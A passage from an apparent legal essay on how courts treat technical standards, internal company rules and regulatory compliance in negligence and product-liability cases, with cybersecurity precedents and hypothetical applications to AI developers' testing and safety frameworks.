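The Illinois Supreme Court was stricter in *Ruffiner v. Material Service Corp* in 1987. William Ruffiner, the chief engineer of a towboat, fell while climbing to the pilot house. A jury awarded $1.25 million after his expert compared the boat's ladders with an ANSI standard for fixed ladders. The standard required rungs at least 16 inches wide, and the boat's were less than 10 inches on one ladder and less than 6 on the other. But ladders of the required size would not have fitted the space available, and ANSI had intended its standard for factories, power stations and other sites on land. The court ordered a new trial. The expert had argued only that the standard and the ladders' designers shared the goal of safety, which the court considered too general.

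A plaintiff could make the same mistake with AI. A document on managing an organisation's risks may be meant to prevent harm, but an expert would still have to connect one of its provisions to the danger that injured the plaintiff. Hurwitz and Lu also expect arguments about which company a document addresses. One firm may train a model, another may build an application on it, and a hospital or bank may use the application. A provision on supervising staff who use the application would be little help in judging how carefully the first firm tested the model.

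### Reliable methods and unfair prejudice

A court can exclude testimony about a relevant technical standard if the expert applies the standard badly. Federal Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. The Supreme Court interpreted this rule in *Daubert* and extended its approach from scientists to engineers and other experts in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). Many states take a similar approach. *Daubert Standard*, published by the law firm network ALFA International, describes the version that Mississippi's highest court set out in 2003, the year after *Fillingane*. Under that version, the judge must find that the testimony is relevant and reliable, whatever the expert's field.

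Experts can strengthen an opinion by applying a technical standard to the facts, but merely mentioning one adds little. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), as Hurwitz and Lu report, a federal judge excluded an expert who had listed the applicable technical standards without using them in the analysis. They also cite *Mustafa v. Halkin Tool* (2007), in which a judge admitted an opinion although the expert's report had not mentioned the relevant ANSI standard. The omission affected only how persuasive the opinion was. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), no technical standard covered the exact point, and the court let the expert use standards he considered equivalent. Plaintiffs in AI cases may often need that flexibility, because many dangerous AI behaviours have no agreed test method.

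Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, the judge may also exclude a relevant standard if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Technical standards carry this danger because they look like law. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003), a tool manufacturer wanted to show that a user had swung a hammer in a way that a published standard advised against. According to Hurwitz and Lu, an Ohio court excluded the standard because jurors might have thought that the user had to obey it.

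In *Williams v. Crane et al* (2015), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah treated two technical standards differently. The plaintiff, who was suing landlords over snow and ice, offered a standard from an association of snow-clearing contractors. The judge excluded it because it described what a careful contractor would do, and jurors might have confused that with what the law required of a landlord. The plaintiff also offered an ASTM standard on safe walking surfaces, which covered new and existing buildings. The judge was willing to admit that one if an expert first explained why it applied to the landlords.

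### What the judge tells the jury

When a jury hears evidence of a technical standard, the judge has to explain how jurors may use it. The judge can err by leaving them free to treat the standard as conclusive or by telling them to ignore it. In *Sawyer v. Dreis & Krump* (1986), New York's highest court held that national standards were properly in evidence, but that the trial judge should have told the jury they were not conclusive. In a New Jersey case about access to a fishing boat, the plaintiff's expert relied partly on a federal workplace rule, and the trial judge told the jury to disregard the rule completely. The New Jersey Superior Court held in 1990 that this was an error, because *McComish* allows experts to base their opinions on such material.

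Model jury instructions help judges present a breach as evidence of negligence without treating it as conclusive. The notes to New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10I* collect cases in which a defendant had broken a statute or regulation. One involved a rule requiring clear viewing panels in schoolroom doors, and the notes describe the violation as "evidence of negligence". If New Jersey jurors may generally treat even the breach of a regulation as evidence to weigh, the breach of a voluntary technical standard can hardly have more force.

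Courts disagree about which element of negligence this evidence supports. The South Carolina Supreme Court said that the playground guidelines helped establish the district's duty. The Oregon Supreme Court treated the duty of reasonable care as a question of law and let the jury use the ANSI standards to decide whether the manufacturer had met it. Oregon's approach makes more sense for voluntary documents, because a committee cannot create a legal duty for strangers by publishing advice, though its advice can help a jury decide whether someone who already owed a duty was careful.

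### What a survey of 107 decisions found

The opinions above are influential but may not be typical. Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, for phrases such as "industry standard" near words about liability. They read the results, kept 107 cases that substantially discussed technical or industry standards, and sorted the disputes along seven axes.

| Axis | What the court has to work out |
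|---|---|
| Theory of liability | Is this a negligence claim or a product claim, and if a product claim, what kind of defect? |
| Function | What does the party want the document to prove? |
| Pedigree | Did it come from a regulator, a committee, the company itself or common practice? |
| Applicability | Does it cover this defendant and this conduct or product? |
| Timing | Did it exist when the defendant acted? |
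| Procedure and expert method | At what stage did the dispute arise, and did the expert use the document properly? |
| Displacement | Does a statute or federal rule give it more force than ordinary evidence? |

Their main finding, that technical standards are rarely conclusive for either side, matches *McComish*, *Hansen* and *Elledge*. They were more surprised that courts seldom debated whether a document defined the standard of care, and spent much more time on whether it would help or mislead the jury.

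The survey has serious limits, some of which the article acknowledges. It does not cover every case, is too small for statistical analysis, and mixes states whose laws differ. It also gives no rates, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how often judges exclude a technical standard or how often the side relying on one wins. Cases that settled, or in which nobody disputed the evidence, would not appear in it.

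Hurwitz and Lu also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the survey and the part on AI, which Hurwitz then revised. They asked it whether it was making anything up and told it to look for false citations, but some errors remained. One footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two cases that the article identifies correctly elsewhere. The article also presents *Fillingane* as an explicit warning about dates, but the court upheld the exclusion of the 1975 document because the plaintiffs disclosed it late, and mentioned dates only in a closing remark. The survey is a good guide to the kinds of argument that arise, but a lawyer should read each opinion before relying on it.

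### What a technical standard can prove, and when

The same document may be admissible for one purpose and not for another. In *McComish*, the plaintiffs used manuals to prove breach by showing that the sling was not built as experienced people would have built it. A technical standard can also help a jury judge a warning. In *Tampa Drug v. Wait* (1958), which the Supreme Court of New Jersey discussed, a Florida jury compared a company's label with labels drawn up by a chemical manufacturers' association. The association's labels gave jurors examples of a fuller or clearer warning, but they did not set the required wording.

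A published standard can also become evidence against a company that advertises compliance with it. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), according to Hurwitz and Lu, a federal court in Maryland let experts testify that a seller had promoted its product as meeting ASTM standards without testing whether it did. The question was whether the seller had any basis for its claim, so the plaintiff did not need to show that ASTM had chosen the right level of safety. An AI developer that advertises conformity with a testing standard could face the same question, even if the standard is a poor measure of reasonable care.

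Dates matter most when a party wants to prove what the defendant knew. The Court of Appeals of Mississippi observed that the 1975 IEEE standard would not have proved what the industry knew in 1974, even if the judge had admitted it. Most manufacturers might not have had the information a year before it was published. This is a fair caution, but the standard would still have had some value as evidence, because a committee usually needs years to agree on a text and its members must have known about the problem before publication. Drafts, minutes or conference papers from 1974 might have shown how far that knowledge had spread.

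A later standard can be more useful for proving that a safer design was feasible. Hurwitz and Lu contrast *Fillingane* with *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a plaintiff rely on an ANSI standard published after the manufacturer had made the machine. The plaintiff used the standard's stability requirements to support the argument that the proposed alternative design could have worked, not to prove what manufacturers knew when the machine was made.

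The distinction is sound, but dates still matter. A design that is practical today may have been impractical ten years ago because the parts did not exist or cost too much. Suppose a developer releases an AI model in March, and in September a standards body publishes a method for testing whether models will help users break into computer networks. The September document does not prove that the developer knew about the method in March, but if the necessary software and test questions were already available then, it can help show that the developer could have run such a test.

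A separate rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 407, prevents a plaintiff from using changes the defendant made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix a danger. The plaintiff may still use those changes to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes it. AI developers update their models often, so judges will probably have to decide many times whether an update is being offered for a permitted purpose.

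### A company's own rules

Companies also write internal rules for their staff, which plaintiffs often find in discovery. These rules can be powerful evidence because a company cannot easily call its own precaution impractical. But the rules may be stricter than the law requires.

The Indiana Supreme Court addressed this difference in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on water in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart store and sued for negligence. The jury saw the company's employee manual, which included procedures for spills. According to Quimbee's case summary, the disputed jury instruction described the manual as evidence of the degree of care that Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary. The court reversed a $600,000 award because this instruction set a subjective standard of care instead of an objective one, according to Sanders's *Instruction based on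 store's safety manual improper*.

The jury could properly see the manual, but the instruction was wrong. Jurors could use the manual to learn which precautions were practical, but they had to decide for themselves what a reasonable shop would do. A company might want spills cleaned up within minutes because wet floors look bad to customers, and a slower response could still be reasonably safe. The ruling also preserves companies' incentive to write strict rules. If every internal rule became a legal minimum, a company's lawyers would advise it to write weaker rules or none.

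A later Indiana court applied the same principle to a school's response to a medical emergency, according to the digest Case Clips (2010). The trial judge had given the jury a list of alleged failures and told it that the plaintiff needed to prove only one. The appeal court objected that jurors could have found the school negligent merely for not having a first-aid team, without asking whether reasonable care required one. It cited the *Wal-Mart* decision for the point that an organisation's policies may exceed ordinary care.

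An AI developer's equivalent of the employee manual is an internal testing policy or a published safety framework. Suppose the policy requires two weeks of adversarial testing before release, and the developer stops after four days to meet a launch date. The policy would help prove that two weeks was feasible and that someone at the company thought it worthwhile. The plaintiff would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have continued, perhaps with evidence of the dangers that the remaining ten days would probably have revealed. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2006 Massachusetts decision, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.*, to support the claim that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk.

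## When following or breaking a standard decides the case

A technical standard that reaches the jury is usually one piece of evidence among many. Sometimes the law gives a standard enough force to decide the case, and sometimes a judge keeps it from the jury. The effect depends mainly on whether a legislature or regulator has adopted the standard, but also on the type of claim and the state. The table lists the effects from weakest to strongest.

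| Legal effect | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The jury never hears whether the defendant met the standard | A scaffold manufacturer in Pennsylvania could not tell jurors that its product met an ANSI standard |
| Some evidence | The jury may consider the standard and decides how much weight it deserves | Playground guidelines in South Carolina |
| Rebuttable presumption | Once one side proves a fact, such as compliance, the court must draw a conclusion from it unless the other side disproves that conclusion | Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety rules |
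| Affirmative defence or conclusive protection | A defendant that pleads and proves compliance wins, even if the claim would otherwise succeed | Michigan's former protection for manufacturers of federally approved drugs |
| Pre-emption | Federal law overrides the state's tort law, so the claim fails | A claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag |

The last three effects normally require a statute or regulation, and a committee cannot create them by publishing a document. They mostly protect defendants who followed a rule, while a separate doctrine, negligence per se, applies to defendants who broke one.

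### Negligence per se

Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law is itself a breach of the standard of care. The jury does not consider whether a reasonable person might have done the same, but the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage.

The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog*, which New York's highest court decided in 1920. A couple were driving a buggy at night without the lights that state law required when an oncoming car hit them and killed the husband. The trial judge let the jury decide whether the missing lights were negligence. Judge Cardozo held that leaving them off without an excuse was negligence in itself. The rule worked against the victims, because a plaintiff's own negligence could defeat the whole claim at the time.

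California's Evidence Code, in section 669, sets out four conditions.

- The defendant broke a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public body.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury came from the kind of event that the law aimed to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group that the law aimed to protect.

Meeting all four creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence in California. The defendant can rebut it by proving that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Other states also recognise excuses. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), pedestrians had walked on the side of a highway that a New York statute told them to avoid. The court excused them because obeying would have put them in greater danger.

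A violation may also have too little to do with the injury to prove negligence. Hurwitz and Lu discuss *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient sued a practitioner who had treated her without a medical licence. New York's highest court required a "logical connection" between the broken law and the alleged carelessness. Lacking a licence did not prove that the treatment was unskilful, so the patient still had to show what the practitioner had done wrong.

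The law must also be reasonably specific. If a rule requires lights after dark, the jury knows exactly what the defendant should have done. Courts tend to treat the breach of a general duty, such as keeping a workplace safe, as evidence of negligence at most, because it does not specify what the defendant had to do. Some states treat even the breach of a specific rule as no more than evidence, as New Jersey's jury instructions do for most violations.

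A voluntary technical standard normally fails the first of California's conditions, because no public body made it law. But if a legislature or agency incorporates the standard by reference, which means naming it in a law and requiring people to follow it, a violation can support negligence per se. States do this for wiring when they adopt the National Electrical Code, and Congress did it in 2008 for ASTM's toy safety standard. Adoption usually covers one edition. An electrician in a state that still enforces the 2017 Code breaks no law by ignoring a requirement that first appeared in 2026, though an injured tenant could offer the newer text as evidence of reasonable care.

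A law requiring companies to follow a standard may have less effect when the standard is vague. Hurwitz and Lu expect that such a law may only inform a court's view of what was reasonable. For example, a statute requiring AI developers to "consider" a risk framework would probably not turn each of the framework's recommendations into a legal duty.

### Compliance as a floor

Breaking a safety law can be enough to establish that a defendant breached the duty of care, but obeying one is rarely enough to establish that the defendant met it. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a jury may find a defendant negligent despite compliance if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Regulators write minimum rules for ordinary conditions, often years before the accident, and they cannot foresee every product or use.

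*The devil is in the details* (Yoka, 2025), a survey of California law by a plaintiffs' lawyer, reports that the state's courts treat compliance with regulations like compliance with custom: it is evidence, but it does not settle whether the defendant was negligent. Even an official certificate may not prove compliance. In *Elsworth v. Beech Aircraft* (1984), the Federal Aviation Administration had certified an aeroplane's design, but the California Supreme Court still allowed the jury to consider negligence per se.

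Meeting the legal minimum occasionally satisfies the standard of care. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child had taken aspirin labelled only in English, and his mother could read only Spanish. State and federal law required warnings only in English. The California Supreme Court adopted that requirement as the standard of care and held that the manufacturer was not liable for omitting a Spanish warning. Yoka explains that a court may accept a regulatory minimum as sufficient in the ordinary circumstances the rule was written for. The decision suits questions such as label language, where a regulator has to choose one policy for a whole market, but it would be harder to extend to a product with an unusual danger.

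### Strict liability in Pennsylvania

Strict product liability does not depend on the manufacturer's care, so courts disagree about whether a jury should hear that the product met a technical standard.

The strictest recent decision came from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn them out of position. The manufacturer's expert planned to testify that the design met an ANSI standard and federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules. Sullivan withdrew his negligence claim at trial, leaving only strict liability, and the judge excluded the evidence.

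The jurors still asked during deliberations whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, a lawyer covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

Justice Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, upheld the exclusion of evidence that the product complied with industry standards. Pennsylvania follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second), under which a seller can be liable for a defective product despite having used "all possible care". Sullivan, the plaintiff, relied on the risk-utility test, which asks whether the likelihood and seriousness of harm outweigh the cost of preventing it. Mundy reasoned that this test concerns the product's characteristics, whereas compliance evidence shows that the manufacturer was careful or that an outside organisation would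 have approved the design.

Mundy wrote that the features that make a product comply are presumably still admissible under the ruling. The manufacturer could therefore have shown how strong the pins were and how much force it took to move them, without saying that the scaffold met the ANSI standard.

Only three of the six justices joined this reasoning. Justice Donohue (2023) supplied the fourth vote on the narrower ground that the manufacturer had never given the trial judge the text of the standard or explained which part of the risk-utility test it would help the jury apply. *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a note by Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends manufacturers, points out that the lack of a majority for the reasoning leaves the law uncertain.

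Donohue used a federal case about ladders to show why it matters how a standard is made. A trade association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers had paid for the ANSI standard in the case. No interest group could hold more than a third of the committee's seats, but manufacturers tested their own ladders under an honour system, and the committee had based the standard on existing designs. A standard written that way may only record what manufacturers already do, and Donohue considered evidence of existing practice irrelevant to strict liability.

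Chief Justice Todd (2023) dissented, mainly because plaintiffs in Pennsylvania may prove that a product broke a standard while defendants may not prove that it met one. According to a brief supporting the manufacturer, which Todd cited, forty-four states admit evidence of compliance with government standards, forty-six admit it for voluntary standards, and only Montana shares Pennsylvania's rule.

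### California's middle course

California admits evidence of industry practice for limited purposes. In April 2010, William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a mountain road in the rain and went off the edge. The crash left him quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because it lacked vehicle stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver recover from a skid. Toyota sold the system as an option. One of its engineers had recommended making it standard, and an expert for Kim estimated the cost at $300 to $350 a truck. The jury also heard that no other manufacturer offered the system on 2005 pickups, and found for Toyota.

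In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, Justice Kruger (2018) held that Toyota could not use its competitors' practice to show that it had acted reasonably, because every pickup on the market might have been defective. But the practice could help jurors judge whether a safer design was feasible and worth its cost, if competitors' choices reflected their own research or experience. Even Kim's lawyers accepted that trade associations' technical standards could be relevant, and Kruger saw no reason to treat competitors' practice differently.

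A California judge now handles the evidence in three steps. First, the party offering it must connect it to causation or to a factor in the risk-benefit test, California's name for the risk-utility test. Second, the judge may still exclude it if it would take too much time or mislead the jury. Third, if the opponent asks in time, the judge must tell jurors what they may and may not use it for.

Justice Dato agreed with the result but worried that jurors would give custom too much weight. He compared evidence of custom to telling jurors that a product had won a consumer award without explaining how the judges chose the winner. He also gave the best answer to the fairness argument that Todd later made, which is that other manufacturers' use of a safety device helps prove the device is practical, but the fact that none of them use it does not prove the product is safe without it.

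California's approach is better, provided judges insist on the first step. Jurors can learn from a well-researched standard which hazards engineers considered and which precautions they found workable. They learn much less from compliance alone. The courts in Donohue and Dato applied different rules, but both asked whether anyone had weighed the relevant risks before settling on the design or the standard.

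An AI developer could have trouble in either state if the standard covered only its management procedures. Proof that a company assigned responsibilities and kept good records is some evidence that it took care, but strict liability does not depend on care, and such proof shows very little about how the company's model behaves.

Plaintiffs can sometimes keep a manufacturer's compliance with standards out of the case. California also treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and compliance is irrelevant under that test. Yoka suggests that plaintiffs consider using that test alone if they expect the manufacturer to rely on compliance. Yoka also reports that plaintiffs often drop their negligence claims before trial to keep out evidence of compliance. Kim dropped his negligence claim before trial, and Sullivan withdrew his during trial.

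The American Law Institute proposed a national rule in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under this rule, a product that does not comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the law addresses. If the product complies, the jury may consider that but can still find a defect. Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations, so violating a voluntary ISO or ASTM standard would not automatically make a product defective. A comment to another section lets manufacturers offer evidence of industry practice, but that evidence is not conclusive either.

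### Presumptions and immunities

Some legislatures have given compliance more weight than courts do. Under section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, passed in 2003, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards that applied at the time of manufacture and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment that they were adequate.

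The presumption requires a mandatory federal standard, so following a voluntary NIST framework or ISO standard would not create it. The standard must also govern the risk that allegedly caused the harm. *Kia Motors Corporation v. Ruiz* (2014) concerned an airbag that had failed to deploy. According to TCJL's *SCOTX Sets Nuclear Verdict Product Liability Case for Oral Argument* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption because the federal rule on belts and airbags did not govern the risk of that failure.

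A Texas appeals court decision about a 2002 Lexus shows how a plaintiff might rebut the presumption. A car struck the Lexus from behind at about 45 miles an hour. The front seats bent backwards, and the parents slid up them and hit heads with their two children, who suffered severe brain injuries. The seats complied with a federal strength requirement that had not changed significantly since 1967, but the family's expert showed jurors videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the same test.

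Justice Nowell (2021), in *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis*, held that the jury could find the seat standard inadequate. Toyota's seats exceeded it by more than 600 per cent and other manufacturers' seats by a wide margin, which suggested that the industry considered it too low. Even Toyota's expert agreed that the standard's figure was inadequate in isolation. Toyota argued that nobody had challenged the separate standards for seat belts, but Nowell held that one inadequate standard was enough. There was also evidence that Toyota had given misleading answers to two senators who asked about seat failures.

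The Texas Supreme Court made rebuttal much harder three years later. Sarah Milburn was riding in the third row of a Honda minivan when a pickup hit it. Her seat belt came down from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor at the hip. The anchor was unlatched, so the belt crossed her chest but not her lap, and the crash left her quadriplegic. In studies her lawyers ran, 50 of 53 people fastened the unanchored belt incorrectly. The jury found the federal standard inadequate, and the trial judge awarded her nearly $26 million.

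In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn* (2024), Justice Lehrmann reversed the award and entered judgment for Honda. Federal rules expressly allowed this type of belt in a folding middle seat. According to The Texas Lawbook, Lehrmann explained that the legislature had entitled manufacturers to rely on a federal agency's "cogent determination" that a design's risks were not unreasonable. Evidence that many people misused the belt was not enough without a comprehensive look at the trade-offs the agency had considered.

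In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn*, two justices of the Supreme Court of Texas objected in dissent that the majority had left plaintiffs only two limited ways to prove a standard inadequate. The statute contains no such limit. The dissenters warned that the presumption had in effect become conclusive (passage reproduced by FindLaw). Justice Blacklock joined the majority but agreed with the dissenters that the legislature had left juries to decide whether a standard is adequate. After *Milburn*, it is doubtful that a lawn chair and a wide safety margin would be enough to rebut the presumption.

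Oklahoma has a similar presumption, which is at issue in another case against Toyota. The law firm Gupta Wessler (2025) argues in an appeal brief for the injured plaintiff that a jury could find that Toyota withheld information relevant to the federal government's view of the standard.

Michigan once went further and gave drug manufacturers almost complete protection. Under a 1995 law, a manufacturer was not liable if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the company had sold it with the approved label. The main exceptions were for companies that had bribed officials or withheld required information. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), people who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen argued that the law unconstitutionally gave the state's power to a federal agency.

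The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the law because the FDA approved drugs for its own reasons, and Michigan had merely attached a legal consequence to a decision that already mattered independently of the law. A private standard written mainly to qualify companies for legal protection would be harder to defend on that reasoning. Michigan repealed the drug law in 2023, but other states still use the same technique in other fields, as Ohio does in its cybersecurity safe harbour.

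### Pre-emption

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal safety rule can bar a state tort claim. This is called pre-emption. It is express if Congress wrote it into the statute, and implied if a court infers it from a conflict between federal and state law.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the leading example of a conflict. Alexis Geier was badly hurt when she crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. She argued that Honda should have fitted one. A federal rule required manufacturers to put passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some of their 1987 cars, and let them choose which kind. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the rule pre-empted her claim, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a gradual introduction of a mix of devices, and a state duty to fit airbags in every car would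 have defeated that plan.

Congress had provided that complying with a federal vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The Court held that this preserved tort claims except those that conflicted with a federal objective. Pre-emption therefore depends heavily on why the agency wrote its rule. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court considered another part of the same standard and allowed the claim, because giving manufacturers a choice of seat belt had not been an important federal aim.

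Whether federal law pre-empts a claim depends heavily on the wording of the statute. Hurwitz and Lu contrast two cases about medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal statute expressly barred certain claims about FDA-approved devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), FDA regulation of a drug's label did not prevent a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The defendant must also raise pre-emption in time. In the Lexus appeal, Toyota argued that federal law overrode part of the Texas statute, but Nowell refused to consider the argument because Toyota had not made it at trial. A voluntary standard cannot pre-empt anything by itself, because it is not federal law.

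### Punitive damages and known dangers

Compliance often helps a defendant most when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the wrongdoer. The plaintiff usually has to prove something like conscious disregard for other people's safety; ordinary carelessness is not enough. A company that made a real effort to meet the accepted standard can therefore argue that it cared about safety, even if it got the design wrong. A New Jersey statute generally bars punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented required information.

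Asking for punitive damages can therefore hurt a plaintiff's case. Yoka notes that courts often admit evidence about standards more freely in these cases, so jurors may hear evidence of compliance that the judge would otherwise have excluded.

Compliance gives much less protection to a company that knew its product was still dangerous. Yoka cites *Hassan v. Ford* (1982) for the rule that a manufacturer may be liable despite meeting regulations if it knew, or had reason to know, of greater dangers. In the best-known example, the 1972 Ford Pinto met the federal fuel-system rules of its day, which did not yet include a rear-collision test. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision, and the company had declined to pay for inexpensive fixes. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial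 judge had reduced from $125 million. In the Lexus case, the Texas appeals court upheld punitive damages of $95.2 million against Toyota although the car had met the federal standards.

These exceptions are especially important for AI because developers often know more about their models than any standard covers. Suppose a standard requires a developer to test whether a chatbot gives instructions for making weapons, and the chatbot passes. During the same tests, staff notice that it encourages distressed users to harm themselves, and the company releases it anyway. If a user is then hurt in that way, the test the chatbot passed did not measure the danger that caused the injury, and the staff's notes would help prove that the company knew about it.

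## Reasonable security: how NIST's cybersecurity documents acquired legal weight

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for how AI standards might affect negligence law. The software changes constantly, attackers look for weaknesses in it, and the best-known American guidance, from NIST, is voluntary. Most of the relevant laws require only "reasonable" security. Over about twenty years, regulators, plaintiffs and state legislatures have turned to technical documents to help define what counts as reasonable.

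### What the documents contain

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. NIST published it a year later and now offers it to organisations of every kind. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These divide into twenty-two categories and then into subcategories, each describing an outcome. One outcome is that the organisation has stated how much risk it will tolerate, but the framework sets no limit on that risk.

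A company starts by writing a "current profile" of the outcomes it already achieves and a "target profile" of those it wants to achieve. It then plans how to close the gaps between them. It can also grade its risk management on four tiers, from "partial", meaning informal and improvised, to "adaptive". NIST stresses that the outcomes are not a checklist. Two similar clinics could both use the framework correctly and end up with very different security, because each sets its own target.

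Three other documents often appear beside the framework in laws and lawsuits.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | How a company shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | A federal agency | Outcomes, with targets that each company chooses | No official certificate exists |
| CIS Controls | The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit | A list of specific defences in order of priority, starting with an inventory of devices | It checks its systems against each control |
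| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Requirements for a management system that assesses and treats security risks | An outside auditor can certify it |
| Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard | A council that the major card companies founded | Detailed technical rules for handling card data | It assesses itself or hires an assessor, as its contracts require |

The CIS Controls are usually better for judging a specific failure, because it is much easier for a plaintiff to prove that a company had no inventory of its computers than that it misunderstood its risks. ISO/IEC 27001 is a process standard, so a certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for managing security, but only indirect evidence that the system works. The payment card rules are detailed and bind companies by contract, but they may have little to do with a theft of medical records.

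### *Wyndham* and fair notice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, polices data security mainly through section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2005 it began using the ban on unfair practices against companies with weak security, and nearly all of them settled. The hotel company Wyndham contested its case in court, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

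Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged basic security failures. Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text, and at least one hotel's system accepted "micros", part of the software developer's name, as both username and password. After the first attack, the company did not monitor its network for the malware the hackers had used, and it later found the same malware on the systems of more than thirty hotels.

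Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which specific security practices the law required. The court had "little trouble" rejecting this. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court treated this as a cost-benefit test that compares the probability and size of the harm with the cost of stronger security, the same three variables as in the Hand formula. A company is entitled to know the test, but not to know in advance how every close case will be decided. After the second break-in, Wyndham had good reason to think it might fail the test.

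The court also used voluntary guidance against Wyndham. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook that recommended firewalls and strong passwords and advised businesses to consider encryption. The guidebook did not present these as legal requirements, but the court thought it could have helped Wyndham foresee that its security might fall short. A NIST document could give a company the same kind of warning, although NIST's cybersecurity framework did not exist until several years after the attacks on Wyndham.

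The ruling decided only that the case could continue. The court took the FTC's allegations as true and did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable.

### *LabMD* and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. Other LimeWire users could download files from the manager's documents folder, which came to include a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company downloaded that file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

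The FTC's commissioners found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered the company to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) because it was too vague to enforce.

The court illustrated the problem with a hypothetical enforcement hearing. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks a safeguard, *x*, and calls an expert who considers *x* essential. LabMD calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as it must. If the judge told LabMD to add *x* anyway, the FTC could return to demand *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up managing the business. Penalties could reach $41,484 for each violation, or for each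 day that a violation continued.

*LabMD* casts no doubt on "reasonable security" as a test in tort law. Juries in negligence cases routinely choose between experts' views of what was reasonable. Their verdicts compensate someone for a past injury, and the plaintiff only has to show that carelessness was more likely than not. The FTC's order, by contrast, would have governed LabMD for at least twenty years and exposed it to penalties for violations. The court also traced the FTC's theory to negligence law and assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice.

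*LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a note by the law firm Debevoise, pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders had similar wording. The decision therefore called those orders into question. From 2019, the agency wrote more specific orders that required safeguards such as encryption and access controls.

An order to follow the NIST framework would have been no easier to enforce. Staff at the FTC (2016) had already told companies that there was "really no such thing" as complying with the framework, because it contains no specific requirements. They considered it consistent with the agency's approach and used it to organise past cases. The accusation that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of its system fitted the guidance on limiting access, and the accusation that the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's had failed to monitor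 its network for intruders came under the "detect" function. Companies could learn from the framework what the FTC was likely to look for, but using it gave them no immunity.

### California's attempt at a minimum

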